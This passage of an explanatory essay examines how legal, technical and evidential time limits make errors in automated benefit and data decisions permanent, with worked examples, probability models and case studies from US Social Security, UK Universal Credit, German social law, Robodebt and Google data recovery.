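# Time limits on correcting automated decisions, and the errors they make permanent

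## When an error in an automated decision becomes permanent

Government agencies, banks and technology companies use software to make very large numbers of decisions, such as how much benefit to pay someone this month, whether to stop a payment, and which files to delete. Some of these decisions are wrong. Staff can usually correct them, but often only for a limited time. A law may set a deadline, the software may be unable to reopen past months, or someone may have deleted the records that would show the right answer. An error is permanent when nobody can fully correct it anymore because such a limit has passed.

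In an invented example, Anna receives a monthly benefit that a computer calculates from her wages and rent. In January 2023 the program starts leaving out part of her rent and underpays her by £50 a month. She doesn't notice, because her benefit already varies with her wages. In July 2025 an adviser going through her papers finds the mistake, and the agency agrees within days. By then she has received 30 incorrect payments and is owed £1,500. The agency can recalculate only the most recent 13 months, so Anna gets £650 and loses the remaining £850.

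The detection lag is the time from an error to its discovery by someone able to act on it. For Anna's first short payment, it was 30 months. Repair time is the time from discovery to the completed correction, which in her case was a matter of days. A correction window is the time after a decision during which staff can still revise it with full effect. A look-back period is how far back a review, recalculation or recovery may reach from the day it happens, which in Anna's case was 13 months.

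Restoration means returning a record or state to what it should have been. Compensation is a later action, such as a refund, that offsets an error without erasing it. *Principles for Remedy*, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's guidance for UK public bodies, puts restoration first. The body should put the person in the position they would have been in without the mistake, and compensate them appropriately if it cannot.

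### Deadlines, look-back periods and irreversible actions

A deadline and a look-back period can both last 13 months and still give different results, because they start from different days. If Anna had 13 months from the original decision to challenge it, an adviser who found the error in month 12 would have recovered all the arrears, while one who found it in month 30 would have recovered no arrears. Under a look-back period, the loss grows gradually, by one month of arrears for each month of delay. The difference disappears if every monthly payment counts as a new decision with its own deadline, because the deadlines then expire one after another.

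Some systems apply both limits, and a person can meet one but not the other. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Lookback Rule* (2023), a post from the office that represents taxpayers within the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), gives an example. Because of the pandemic, the IRS postponed the filing deadline for 2019 tax returns from 15 April to 15 July 2020. A taxpayer who filed on 15 July 2020 had three years from that day to claim a refund, so a claim on 14 July 2023 was in time. But the refund could not exceed the tax he had paid in the three years before the claim, and the law treated tax withheld from his wages as paid on 15 April 2020, so his refund was $0. The IRS received nearly 34 million 2019 returns during the postponement, though only some of those taxpayers would have had a refund to claim so late.

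Some actions are irreversible from the start. If the agency's software mails Anna's medical report to a stranger, H, the length of the correction window, is zero. Faster detection can allow a correction before a deadline, but an error like this one can only be prevented. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending messages and deleting files, take both irreversible actions and actions that can be reversed for a limited time.

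### Legal, technical and evidential limits

How a correction window might be reopened depends on what closed it. If a legal limit closed it, the organisation has no power to revise the decision, however clear the mistake, unless the law leaves it some discretion or is changed. Both remedies were used for the refund problem. The IRS first used an existing power to disregard the postponement, but only for the two pandemic filing seasons, so taxpayers who got extra time after a storm or flood still faced the problem. The U.S. Congress then changed the look-back calculation for disaster postponements generally in the *Disaster Related Extension of Deadlines Act*, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) reported in January of that year.

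When the limit is technical, staff have the power to revise a decision but the software cannot recalculate the period in question, so they have to do the work by hand. *Underpayments*, guidance from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions on the benefit Universal Credit, provides for this. The system pays arrears automatically where it can, and otherwise prompts staff to pay them manually through a separate payment system.

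An evidential limit arises when the records that would prove the error, or show the right answer, no longer exist. They can then only be reconstructed from other sources, which takes luck as well as effort. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large systems, describes a case from 2012. On 6 February, a new version of a program for deleting unwanted music files made its first run in the Google Music service. On 6 March, a user reported that tracks were being skipped. Two days later, engineers established that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references belonging to 21,000 users. Backup tapes held 436,223 of the tracks, but the program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before they were backed up. Most of those were store-bought or promotional tracks, and the store still had its own copies. Google got the affected users' software to upload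 the rest again, which was possible only if the users had kept their original files.

The limits operate side by side, so the shortest of them sets the real window:

H = min(H_legal, H_technical, H_evidential)

A longer legal deadline for correcting a decision does not help a claimant who cannot show that there was an error. In UK benefit law, an "official error" is roughly a mistake by the authority to which no outsider contributed. Williams explains in *Catalogue of errors* that a claimant can have a decision containing such an error revised however old it is. But the claimant must still show that the error occurred, and Williams notes that officials often leave no detailed record of their reasons, so an adviser has to infer the mistake from whatever papers survive.

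### The arithmetic of late discovery

Write D for the detection lag and R for the repair time. A single error can be corrected in full only if

D + R ≤ H

with H running from the day of the error. Where lodging a request stops the clock, R is only the time it takes to lodge one.

For an error that repeats, let a be the monthly amount, n the number of months it has repeated by the time of the correction, and H the look-back period in months. The correction reaches the latest H months and no further, so

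permanent loss = a × max(0, n − H)

Anna therefore loses £50 × (30 − 13) = £850 and recovers £50 × 13 = £650. Once n exceeds H, the recovered amount stops growing. If the adviser had become involved after 60 months, Anna would have recovered the same £650 and lost £2,350.

An agency planning ahead does not know how long any particular error will stay hidden. It can ask what share of all errors will outlast the window. The simplest model gives every undiscovered error the same chance of discovery each month, regardless of age. The detection lag then follows an exponential distribution, and if its mean is μ, the share of errors that become permanent is

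e^(−(H − R)/μ)

If the mean lag is 6 months and the window is 12 months, the share of errors that become permanent is e^(−2), or 13.5%, with immediate repair. If repair takes 3 months, staff must find the error within 9 months, and the share rises to e^(−1.5), or 22%. An agency that looked only at the mean lag, which is half the window, might expect almost no permanent errors.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the window and the repair time are fixed, that errors come to light independently, and that every error eventually comes to light. The last assumption is optimistic. If one error in twenty never surfaces, the share of errors that become permanent rises from 13.5% to about 18%. The constant chance of discovery is also doubtful for benefits, since people probably check last month's payment more often than one from two years ago. If so, old errors are harder to find than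 in the model, and more of them become permanent.

Some evidence for the exponential shape comes from another field. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long security flaws remain in open-source software and found that their lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. The average was around four years, ranging from about two for the browser project Chromium to about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. A flaw's lifetime includes the time taken to detect and repair it. If errors in a benefit system lasted four years on average and followed the same distribution, 78% of them would outlast a 12-month window. This is not an estimate for benefits, but it shows that a mean lag of six months is not a pessimistic assumption.

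The mean detection lag is the wrong measure for judging whether errors will become permanent. Each row of the following table has a mean lag of 6 months and a correction window of 12 months.

| How errors come to light | Permanent if repair is immediate | Permanent if repair takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| All after exactly 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| A perfect check once a year, with errors spread evenly over the year | 0% | 25% |
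| The same chance of discovery every month | 13.5% | 22% |
| 80% after 1 month, 20% after 26 months | 20% | 20% |

Errors become permanent only in the tail of the distribution, where discovery takes longer than H − R. The agency in the last row finds four in five errors within a month, but it still has the worst result of the four rows when repair is immediate. Finding those easy cases faster would lower the mean discovery time without preventing any permanent errors.

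The permanent loss is just as concentrated. Under the exponential model, with a 12-month look-back period and immediate repair, an error of £50 a month causes an average permanent loss of a × μ × e^(−H/μ), or about £41. In 86.5% of cases nothing is permanently lost, while the other 13.5% lose an average of £300 each, because an error that has already lasted 12 months lasts another six on average.

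Published figures on detection tend to describe typical cases. Google's chapter reports that services commonly keep deleted data recoverable for 15 to 60 days, and argues that there may not be a strong case for keeping it longer, since in the company's experience the majority of problems come to light within 60 days. That wording leaves open how many surface later. Google has reasons to set a limit, because storage costs money and users who delete something expect it to be gone. But the chapter also reports that, in a study of 19 data recoveries, the hardest involved low-grade damage that staff discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live.

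The longest delays in finding errors are also hard to measure. A system that has run for one year cannot have recorded a three-year delay, and undiscovered errors do not appear in the statistics. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of the flaws fixed in a given year has been rising as the code gets older. An agency that bases its time limit for corrections on its early experience will probably set it too short.

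### Why automated errors are found late

Automation prevents some errors, but others remain. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity that is otherwise critical of how Universal Credit's software applies the law, accepts in *Universal credit and access to justice* (2023) that automated calculation avoids some of the human error of a manual system. It also credits automation with helping the department process nearly one million claims in a fortnight early in the pandemic.

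Engineers who study digital archives call faults of this kind latent. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues (2006) distinguish latent faults, which occur long before anyone detects them, from visible faults, such as the crash of a whole disk. A patch of disk may decay, for example, and go unnoticed until somebody tries to read it. They model data held in two copies. The data are lost permanently if the second copy fails before someone has found and repaired the fault in the first. For a latent fault, this "window of vulnerability" is detection time plus repair time, which is D + R again. The unpredictable moment at which the other copy fails takes the place of H.

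In their calculations, the chance of losing data depends heavily on D. For one model of disk, they put the repair time at 20 minutes. If nobody searches for latent faults, the chance of losing the data within 50 years is 79.0%. If a program reads through a copy three times a year, the chance drops to 0.8%, although a fault still goes unnoticed for an average of 1,460 hours, or two months. They assume that the search catches every fault, which they call unrealistic. They also warn against relying on users to find the damage, because people open most items in an archive so rarely that faults accumulate faster than anyone can repair them.

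Benefit software has the same weakness and a worse one, which is that a mistake in a coded rule affects everyone to whom the rule applies. A disk fault usually damages one item, and a clerk who makes a mistake in one file may get the next one right. The royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that generated welfare debts automatically, described the system as extremely rigid. According to the iTnews article *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission found that coded rules would stay in place until a person changed them.

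When one coded mistake affects many people, the errors do not come to light independently. If 1,000 people suffer from 1,000 unrelated mistakes, with a mean lag of 6 months before discovery, a 12-month window for correction and immediate repair, about 135 of the mistakes will be found too late. If one coded mistake affects all 1,000 people on the same day, a single discovery reveals every case, so there is an 86.5% chance that nobody is too late and a 13.5% chance that everybody is. The expected number of late cases is the same, but the agency now faces a small risk of a very large failure, and it cannot work out the size of that risk from years of good results.

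A mistake in the code is also hard to see in any one case. In Universal Credit, the department initially assigns wages to a month by the date it receives the data, even if the worker was paid earlier. When a wage is assigned to the wrong month, the employer, the amount and the total can all be correct, so an official who checks the arithmetic finds nothing wrong. MoneySavingExpert, a consumer website, reports that errors connected with this data feed affected around one in 18 working claimants in 2022.

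The best-documented delay in detecting an error comes from an Australian system that administers payments to job seekers and penalises those who miss their obligations. The law required an official to decide whether to cancel a payment, but the software cancelled payments without that decision. *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, published by iTnews, quotes the Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that the error went undetected from April 2022 until September 2023. Those 17 months were five more than the window in the example above, and repair had not yet begun. Outside lawyers found the error while advising the department on something else. The department's quality assurance missed the unlawful cancellations for over two years, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*.

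Information Age reported that 1,009 job seekers were affected, in a system that covers around 740,000 people. At that rate, a random sample of 500 files would contain no affected case about half the time. Because the mistake was in the coded rule itself, even a reviewer who drew an affected case would have seen a cancellation that matched the rule.

When internal checks fail, the person affected has to discover the error, as Google Music's users did. A listener can notice that a song is missing, but Anna would have to know what her benefit ought to be, and software calculates it because few people can work it out themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Inquiry into the use and governance of artificial intelligence systems*, a submission to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, argues that it would not be fair or just for an agency to rely on people's right to challenge wrong decisions instead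 of continuously checking its own decisions. People who do not know they have lost money also will not complain, however long the time limit. Google's mail service, by contrast, runs automatic checks on its stored data every day, and its developers expect to hear of an inconsistency within 24 hours.

### When the payment is right and the record is wrong

Suppose the agency works around its 13-month limit and pays Anna the full £1,500 manually. Its system of record, the database whose entries it treats as authoritative, still shows the 30 old awards. Has the agency corrected the error?

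Anna has her money, but the wrong entry can still do harm because other programs read such entries. A later review may compare the payments with the recorded awards and conclude that she received £1,500 too much. Google's engineers observe that bad data spreads as other records copy it or link to it. Under the DWP guidance on underpayments, many arrears go first to a debt team, which can set them against money the claimant owes, so a false debt on file could use up a correct payment.

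By the definitions above, Anna has received compensation. The wrong record is a second error with its own window for correction, and it becomes permanent when staff can no longer amend it. A fair test of a correction is whether a later decision that uses the record would be correct. A dated correction that the software reads would pass this test, even if the old entries were still visible, but a free-text note that only staff can see would fail it.

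Overwriting the old entries creates a different problem, because it erases the evidence of the error. In the discussion thread *Correction of UC journal records*, a British welfare adviser complained that the payments page of Universal Credit accounts changed retrospectively and kept no trace of the earlier figures. This is one adviser's account of one version of the software, but if it is accurate, a claimant could have a correct record and no way to show that it had ever been wrong. This can also affect people who have not complained. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Putting things right* says the remedy should extend, where appropriate, to others who suffered from the same fault. The quickest way to find them is to search for the wrong figures, which the correction has erased.

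## Legal time limits on reopening a decision

A legal limit can keep a decision in force even when everyone involved agrees that it is wrong. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits. If it discovers that an old mistake has made someone's benefit too high, it may have to keep paying the higher amount, as it once told the public, "even though we know it is wrong". The statement appears in SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration's Administrative Finality Policy* (2021), an audit by the agency's inspector general. Under the principle of administrative finality, a decision binds both sides once the time for appeal has run out, and the agency can then reopen it only for certain reasons and within certain periods.

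### The case for finality

The usual argument for time limits is that people must be able to rely on decisions, evidence gets worse with age, reviews cost money, and budgets have to close. Some of these reasons hold up better than others when the agency itself made the mistake and repeated it in many cases.

SSA justifies the limits mainly on the grounds that people should be able to trust a decision about their benefits, and that correcting the agency's own errors could cause them hardship. Someone who has lived on a pension for ten years has made plans around it. But this argument only covers corrections that take money away, since nobody relies on being underpaid. From audits published between 2005 and 2018, SSA OIG projected that SSA had left $671 million of past errors uncorrected because of finality. Of that, $432 million was owed to beneficiaries, the people the policy is meant to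 protect. Nearly all of the $432 million came from two audits of widows and widowers, so the share owed to beneficiaries reflects what the auditors chose to examine.

Other rules protect people who relied on a mistake. The US Railroad Retirement Board, which runs a separate scheme for railway workers, can correct certain errors at any time but reduces benefits only for later months. SSA can waive repayment if, for example, someone bought a more expensive home because of the benefit they were awarded.

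The premise about evidence is strongest in disputes about facts. Employers close and people throw away payslips, so a decision made soon after the events may be more accurate than a new one made 20 years later. But if the mistake was in the code, and the agency still has the program and the data it used, the agency can rerun the calculation without relying on anyone's memory. If the software never collected information about rent, however, the agency still needs those old facts from the claimant.

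An SSA working group considered correcting ongoing payments in 2017 and initially rejected the idea, partly because of the workload. Staff would have to reopen every wrong decision, give each person notice and a chance to respond, and deal with the appeals. The average hearing already took as long as 595 days in fiscal year 2018. The workload would be smaller for a mistake in software, because one search can find the affected cases, one program can recalculate them, and people who receive arrears have little reason to appeal. Some manual work would remain, because staff generally have to prepare the notices for revised decisions in SSA's main programme by hand. According to SSA OIG's *Significance of Administrative Finality in the Social Security Administration's Programs* (2012), the agency had not analysed what changing the rules would cost.

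The budget argument for a time limit is stronger when an error is systematic, because thousands of people may become entitled to arrears at once. But the limit only moves the cost from the public budget to the people the agency underpaid. It also rewards slow detection, since each month of delay beyond the look-back period saves the agency a month of arrears, and often only the agency can search for the mistake.

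Overall, these premises support a limit on taking money back better than they support a limit on paying arrears. They also fit individual disputes about facts better than mistakes in code.

### Reopening rules in US Social Security

SSA's two main programmes have different time limits for reopening a decision. One, under Title II of the Social Security Act, uses payroll taxes to pay benefits that depend on a worker's earnings. The other, Supplemental Security Income (SSI), is for people with low income and few assets who are aged, blind or disabled. In both programmes, the time runs from the date of the notice of the original decision.

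| Reason for reopening | Title II | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Good cause | Within 4 years | Within 2 years |
| Fraud or similar fault | At any time | At any time |
| Other listed cases | At any time | None |

"Similar fault" means knowingly giving SSA incorrect or incomplete information, or concealing something material. SSA's *Conditions for reopening* lists the other cases in which staff can reopen a Title II decision at any time:

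- Someone else claims on the same worker's earnings record, and allowing that claim would reduce the first person's benefit.
- A worker whom SSA believed dead is alive, or a death that the claimant could not prove is later established.
- The Railroad Retirement Board has awarded duplicate benefits on the same record.
- SSA wrongly granted or refused wage credits for military service or wartime internment because of another federal benefit.
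- A criminal conviction affects entitlement, or a court overturns such a conviction. There is a separate provision for people who killed the worker on whose record they claim.
- SSA found that the claimant lacked enough insured earnings, but it later credits missing earnings of which it or the Railroad Retirement Board already held evidence.
- The decision was unfavourable to the person because of a clerical error, or an error apparent on the face of the evidence considered at the time.

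The last two matter most for automated decisions. If a program ignores wages that are in the file, SSA can correct an underpayment no matter how old it is, but it cannot use the same ground to correct an overpayment.

US federal regulations define good cause narrowly (eCFR, *Good cause for reopening*). It requires new and material evidence, a clerical error in the computation, or an error that is clear on the face of the original evidence. A change of legal interpretation is not good cause, and SSA's manual for hearings counts Supreme Court decisions and court orders in class actions among such changes (SSA, 2017).

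This distinction could mean that software errors are treated differently even when they look the same to claimants. If a programmer types the wrong rate into a formula, the result is probably a clerical error. If the program correctly applies the agency's misreading of a rule, and a court rejects that reading five years later, the ruling alone does not give SSA good cause to reopen the old decisions. UK law similarly excludes from its definition of official error any mistake of law revealed only by a later ruling of the Upper Tribunal or a court. Systematic errors of interpretation can therefore be the hardest to correct.

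SSI and Title II also differ in what happens after the limit has passed. SSA treats every monthly SSI payment as a new initial decision, so it can correct future payments whenever it finds a mistake, and past payments going back two years. This works like Anna's look-back period, with 24 months instead of 13. Monthly Title II payments are not new decisions, so once the four years are over and no exception applies, the wrong amount generally continues until the person dies or SSA makes a new payment decision, such as when a disability benefit becomes a retirement benefit.

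Suppose a Title II pension that SSA will pay for 20 years is $50 a month too low because of a fact that only new evidence can prove. SSA can correct every payment if the evidence arrives after 47 months, but if it arrives after 49 months, the person may lose $50 in all 240 months, or $12,000. About $9,550 of this is from payments not yet due when the evidence arrives.

The 2012 audit by SSA OIG describes real cases of overpayment. One woman had received two full benefits since July 1982, one on her own record and one on her late husband's. The error had cost about $215,000 by the time of the audit. Roughly $40,000 of that had accrued since 2007, when the inspector general first recommended changing the rules. SSA could neither recover the money nor stop the excess payments.

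Some of these errors became permanent after SSA had found them. In one case, staff calculated a pension in April 1991 and in 1994 removed earnings wrongly recorded for 1990. Nobody recalculated the pension until a year later, after the four-year limit had passed. The case comes from a 2007 audit by SSA OIG, which found that staff had corrected the earnings record in time but left the benefit unchanged for 40 of 156 beneficiaries. A program that recalculated the benefit whenever someone changed the earnings record could have prevented these losses.

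SSA could change its finality rules by regulation, without new legislation. It agreed in 2012 to re-evaluate them, asked for public comments in 2013, and later gave December 2022 as its target for implementing changes. Its staff instructions, *Corrective Actions on Erroneous Awards and Improper Payments in Disability Claims* (December 2025), still give the same limits of one, two and four years. If staff discover too late to reopen the decision that they paid a disability claim they should have denied, they have to start a review of whether the person is disabled now.

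### The time limit on earnings records

A Title II pension depends on earnings over a whole working life, so a mistake in someone's record at 30 can reduce their pension at 70. The earnings record has its own time limit for corrections, which SSA's *Time Limit for Correcting Earnings Records* gives as three years, three months and 15 days after the year in which the person earned the income. For example, SSA could correct a record of 2020 wages until 15 April 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Payroll in Practice* (2023). After the limit, an existing entry becomes conclusive evidence of what the person earned, according to the regulation that J. J. Keller (2025) reproduces, so better evidence makes no difference unless an exception applies. SSA cannot remove this limit by regulation because it comes from the Social Security Act itself, as SSA (1985) explains in instructions telling staff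 not to confuse it with administrative finality.

Bloomberg Tax describes the record as final on the day after the deadline, but there are many exceptions. Under SSA's *Correction of the record of your earnings after the time limit ends*, the agency may still do the following:

- make the record agree with a tax return, although a self-employed person's late return can only reduce the recorded income;
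- replace wages that it entered by mistake with self-employment income, up to the same amount, if the person filed the necessary return in time;
- act on a correction request or benefit application that it received before the limit, until its decision on that request or application becomes final;
- transfer earnings to or from the Railroad Retirement Board, or enter railway earnings that the board certifies;
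- complete an investigation that it started in time, although it can use this ground to remove earnings only if it acted as promptly as circumstances allowed;
- correct errors that it can identify from its own records, entries that resulted from fraud, and earnings entered for the wrong person or period;
- add wages if the record shows none, or too little, from an employer for that period;
- add wages that someone receives under a settlement or ruling that enforces employment rights.

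An employee whose employer failed to report her wages can still have them added to her record decades later if she can prove them, but a self-employed person who files a return after the limit cannot have the extra income added. The stricter rule for the self-employed is presumably meant to stop people from declaring old income only when they want a higher pension.

### Revision and supersession in the UK

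UK benefit law has two ways of changing a decision, and the choice between them can matter more than the deadline. A revision corrects the decision from its original date, while a supersession replaces it with a new decision that takes effect only from a later date. Stevens and Williams explain in *Not finding fault* that a claimant who asks within one month can get a wrong decision revised whatever caused the mistake, even if the claimant made it.

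The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can extend the one-month limit by up to 12 months, to 13 in total. The claimant has to identify the decision and explain the delay, and there must be special circumstances. Under DWP's guidance on Universal Credit, *Mandatory Reconsiderations*, these can include illness, learning difficulties and ignorance of the time limit, and staff should refuse a late request only in exceptional cases. After 13 months, a revision needs a specific ground, such as official error.

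In practice, a claimant who applies within the 13 months may still not get a revision. Stevens and Williams describe claimants who had not declared their rent, perhaps because they did not realise that Universal Credit could cover it or because nobody asked them the right questions. They asked for a revision within the extended period, but DWP blamed them for the omission and treated the information as a late report of a change in circumstances. It then superseded the decision, so the rent counted only from a later date. Stevens and Williams point out that only DWP's knowledge of the rent had changed. The regulations also forbid DWP to supersede a decision that it can revise.

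There is a similar conflict over appeals. Under the guidance, a claimant has no right of appeal if DWP rejects their reasons for making a late request. Stevens and Williams cite a three-judge ruling that the claimant can appeal if the late request met the procedural conditions. A claimant who relied on the guidance could give up a valid case.

The Upper Tribunal pension case *MR v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (RP)* (December 2025) shows how much depends on choosing the right route. A woman reached pension age on 2 March 2022 and first claimed her state pension on 27 February 2023. DWP refused because her National Insurance record, which the tax authority HMRC keeps, showed no qualifying years. In September 2023 HMRC added the credits she should have had for 1981 to 1997, when she had responsibilities at home. This gave her 15 qualifying years, and she claimed again on 9 December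 2023.

DWP accepted the second claim but backdated it by only 12 months, the legal maximum, which left the period from 3 March to 8 December 2022 unpaid. She received £82.96 a week, including a small supplement for starting her pension late, so the missing 40 weeks were worth roughly £3,300. The First-tier Tribunal, which heard her first appeal, agreed with DWP that nothing more was possible.

The Upper Tribunal agreed that a new claim could be backdated only 12 months. But the old refusal covered the missing period, so both DWP and the lower tribunal should have asked whether that refusal could be revised. Staff can revise a decision at any time for official error, which includes errors by HMRC. By then DWP supported the appeal, and the Upper Tribunal revised the refusal and awarded the pension from 3 March 2022.

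The claimant avoided the 12-month limit because she first claimed before HMRC had corrected her faulty record, and the resulting refusal could be revised. A woman with the same record who waited for the correction before claiming would have had no refusal to revise, so the limit would have applied. The law set no time limit on revising the claimant's refusal, but she had to appeal twice to get it revised.

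### Germany's fixed look-back period

In Germany, section 44 of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X) requires an authority to withdraw a decision that wrongly denied someone social benefits, even after the time for appeal has passed. This applies whether the authority misread the law or had the wrong facts, unless the person deliberately gave false information. The authority then pays up to four years of arrears.

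The four years are counted back from the start of the calendar year in which the person applies or the authority acts on its own initiative. An application in November 2025 reaches back to 1 January 2021, almost five years. For basic income support for job seekers, section 40 of the second book replaces the four years with one, so the same application reaches back only to 1 January 2024. The authority also need not withdraw a basic income decision if the claimant applies more than four years after the end of the year in which the authority notified the claimant of it.

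Anna's missing £50 a month from January 2023 shows how far these rules differ. The table assumes that a single decision set her award and that she applied as soon as the adviser found the error.

| Rule | Arrears paid if found after 30 months (£1,500 owed) | Arrears paid if found after 60 months (£3,000 owed) |
|---|---|---|
| UK, official error | £1,500 | £3,000 |
| UK, no specific ground for revision | £0 | £0 |
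| US Title II, error clear from the original evidence | £1,500 | £3,000 |
| US Title II, new evidence needed | £1,500 | £0 |
| US SSI, good cause | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| Germany, general rule | £1,500 | £2,400 |
| Germany, basic income support | £900 | £0 |

Under the rule for basic income support, an application in July 2025 covers all of 2024 and half of 2025. Anna would get nothing from an application in January 2028, because a decision from January 2023 can be challenged only until the end of 2027. She would get less under the German rules than under the UK rule for official errors, but she would not have to show who was at fault, which helps if the cause is hidden in the software.

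### When the clock starts

In the formula D + R ≤ H, the window runs from the day of the error. Most of these laws start it when the agency sends notice of its decision, which is nearly the same day for an automated decision. Notice helps only if it lets the person recognise the mistake. A letter that gives Anna her monthly total may meet the legal requirement without showing her that part of her rent is missing.

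SSA applies this rule strictly. SSA (2024) gives the example of a decision notified on 10 April 1988, which staff revised in March 1991 and again in February 1992. From 11 April 1992 they could no longer reopen any of the versions for good cause, because the four years ran from the first notice. Staff would have had only about ten weeks to correct a new mistake in the February revision on that ground. The four years run even if the notice was defective, for instance because it left out the paragraph about appeals.

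The Michigan Supreme Court chose a different starting point for the time limit in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019). From 2013 to 2015, the state used its MiDAS software to accuse thousands of unemployed people of fraud, often without any human review. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 fully automated findings, it reversed about 93% of them. Many people missed the accusations because they went to online accounts the recipients no longer checked. They found out when the agency took their tax refunds or part of their wages.

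People who wanted to sue the state had six months from the event that gave rise to their claim. A lower court counted from the notices and ruled that the plaintiffs were too late. The Supreme Court counted from the day the agency took their money, which put two of the three named plaintiffs in time. The third lost his claim because the agency had taken his money earlier, and the court did not allow the six months to run from the day a plaintiff discovered what had happened.

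If the time limit runs from discovery, D drops out of the formula and the condition becomes R ≤ H, so the person is no longer at a disadvantage because a mistake was well hidden. But such a window might never close, and people can disagree about when someone knew enough to act. A second, longer limit from the date of the decision can deal with this. For example, German authorities that want to withdraw an over-generous award for past periods must act within one year of learning the relevant facts, and usually within ten years of the decision.

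A deadline that starts when an error is discovered also pushes the agency to finish the repair. Under SSA's rules, the time for reopening a decision can run out while the agency delays, as it did for the 40 beneficiaries whose pensions nobody recalculated. The inspector general has recommended deadlines for staff to resolve certain alerts about SSI recipients' income before finality applies or the system overwrites the data. SSA disagreed but plans to keep the data for longer, according to its *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*.

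### When the agency can reach further back than the person

Time limits often depend on who asks for the correction. The Congressional Research Service's *Overpayments in the Social Security Administration's Programs* (2024) reports that no law or regulation limits how far back SSA can look for overpayments. A person who disputes one generally has 60 days from receiving the notice to ask for reconsideration, though they can ask SSA to waive the debt at any time. If SSA overpaid a child, it may resume collection when that child claims benefits as an adult, possibly more than 40 years later.

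The unlimited look-back seems to contradict the audits, which describe thousands of overpayments that SSA could not pursue. Both can be true if the look-back applies only where SSA can still reopen the decision behind the payment, or does not need to reopen one. Finality would then protect people from debts caused by the agency's old miscalculations, but not, for example, from debts based on fraud.

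Australia's Robodebt scheme had a more damaging asymmetry, because the government questioned payments from years earlier and many people no longer had the payslips to respond. Between 2015 and 2019, it compared people's welfare payments with their annual income from tax records, averaged over the year. If the two didn't match, people had to explain what they had earned in particular fortnights, in some cases as far back as 2010–11. When they couldn't, the government based a debt on the averaged figure. Averaging misstates the fortnightly income of anyone whose earnings vary, and the law did not permit the government to base debts on it alone. In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people.

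While the scheme was running, Parliament abolished the six-year limit on court action to recover welfare debts, with effect from January 2017. By contrast, an underpaid person who asked for a review more than 13 weeks after notice of a decision could generally get arrears only from the date of the request. In its July 2023 report, the royal commission recommended restoring the six-year limit, because it saw no reason to treat welfare recipients differently from other debtors.

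An agency can justify a longer time limit for itself than for claimants when someone hid a fact, such as a job, that it could only discover later. That reason doesn't apply when the agency misread data it already had, and in that situation the person is less likely to have kept the evidence. German law takes this into account. An authority that overpaid someone through its own mistake can normally withdraw the award only within two years and only for future payments, while a person it underpaid can usually claim four years of arrears.

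## Software that cannot recalculate the past

A technical limit can make correction impossible long before the legal deadline. To recalculate a past month, a program needs the facts about that month, the rules and rates that applied at the time, and a record of what the agency paid. It must also be able to save the new result. Ordinary maintenance can remove any of these without affecting current payments, so staff may not notice until someone asks for a correction.

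### How old months become impossible to recalculate

Suppose an agency pays a benefit of £900 a month minus 55p for every pound of wages. Ben, another invented claimant, earned £1,000 in March 2026, so he should have received £350. His employer incorrectly reported £1,200, so he received £240. Whether the agency can fix this depends on when it receives the correct figure and what has happened to the system by then.

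The correction can fail within days if the agency handles wage reports by stream processing, where a program updates its totals continuously as data arrive. Some reports arrive late, so the program keeps an estimate, called a watermark, of the date up to which it has received everything. When the watermark passes 31 March, the program publishes the March total. A setting called allowed lateness determines how far past 31 March the watermark can move before the program deletes its working data for March and ignores later reports for that month. With an allowed lateness of seven days, a corrected March wage has no effect once the watermark has passed 7 April.

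In Apache Flink, a widely used stream processor, the default allowed lateness is zero. Flink drops late reports without raising an error unless engineers configure it to save them separately. A longer allowance requires more storage, and every program that uses the March total must be able to accept a revised one. A website that counts its visitors can lose a few late reports without much harm, but in a benefit system one report may record somebody's entire wage. The agency can avoid the loss if it keeps the original reports elsewhere and can run the calculation again.

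If the program accepts the new figure, it may overwrite the old £1,200 with £1,000. The recorded wage is then correct, but the agency no longer has the figure that explains its original payment.

Accounting rules can also block the correction. Finance departments close a month or year after checking it, and the software then rejects entries dated in that period. Staff have to enter the correction in the current month instead, which often but not always gives the right total. If they enter minus £200 of wages in September and Ben earned £800 that month, his September benefit rises by the missing £110, but if he was out of work, there are no wages to subtract the £200 from and he recovers nothing.

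The rates change too. If the agency raises the basic amount from £900 to £930 in April and the program stores only the current rate, recalculating March gives Ben £380, which is £30 too much. A few years later, the agency may move its old records to cheaper storage that the benefit program can't read. Staff can still retrieve the records, but have to do the calculation themselves.

An agency loses the ability to recalculate past months most abruptly when it replaces its system and copies only current awards and debts to the new one. On its first day, the new software can't recalculate any past month, so H_technical is zero. H_technical then grows by one month every month, so after half a year the software can go back six months, even if the law allows 13.

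### One correction in two kinds of table

Most of these losses come from choices about how to store data. Suppose Ben's corrected wage reaches the agency on 15 September 2026. In an overwriting table, there is only ever one row for March:

| When someone looks | Month | Wages | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 September | March 2026 | £1,200 | £240 |
| From 15 September | March 2026 | £1,000 | £350 |

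After the change, the table no longer shows that the agency once believed Ben had earned £1,200 and set his award at £240. An official who treats the award column as a list of payments will conclude that Ben has already received £350.

A bitemporal table stores two dates for each fact, one for when it was true and one for when the agency recorded it. Staff add rows but never change or delete them, so the table is append-only. In this version, the employer also sends a second correction on 1 October:

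| Month in which the wages were earned | Date recorded | Wages | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 2 April 2026 | £1,200 | £240.00 |
| March 2026 | 15 September 2026 | £1,000 | £350.00 |
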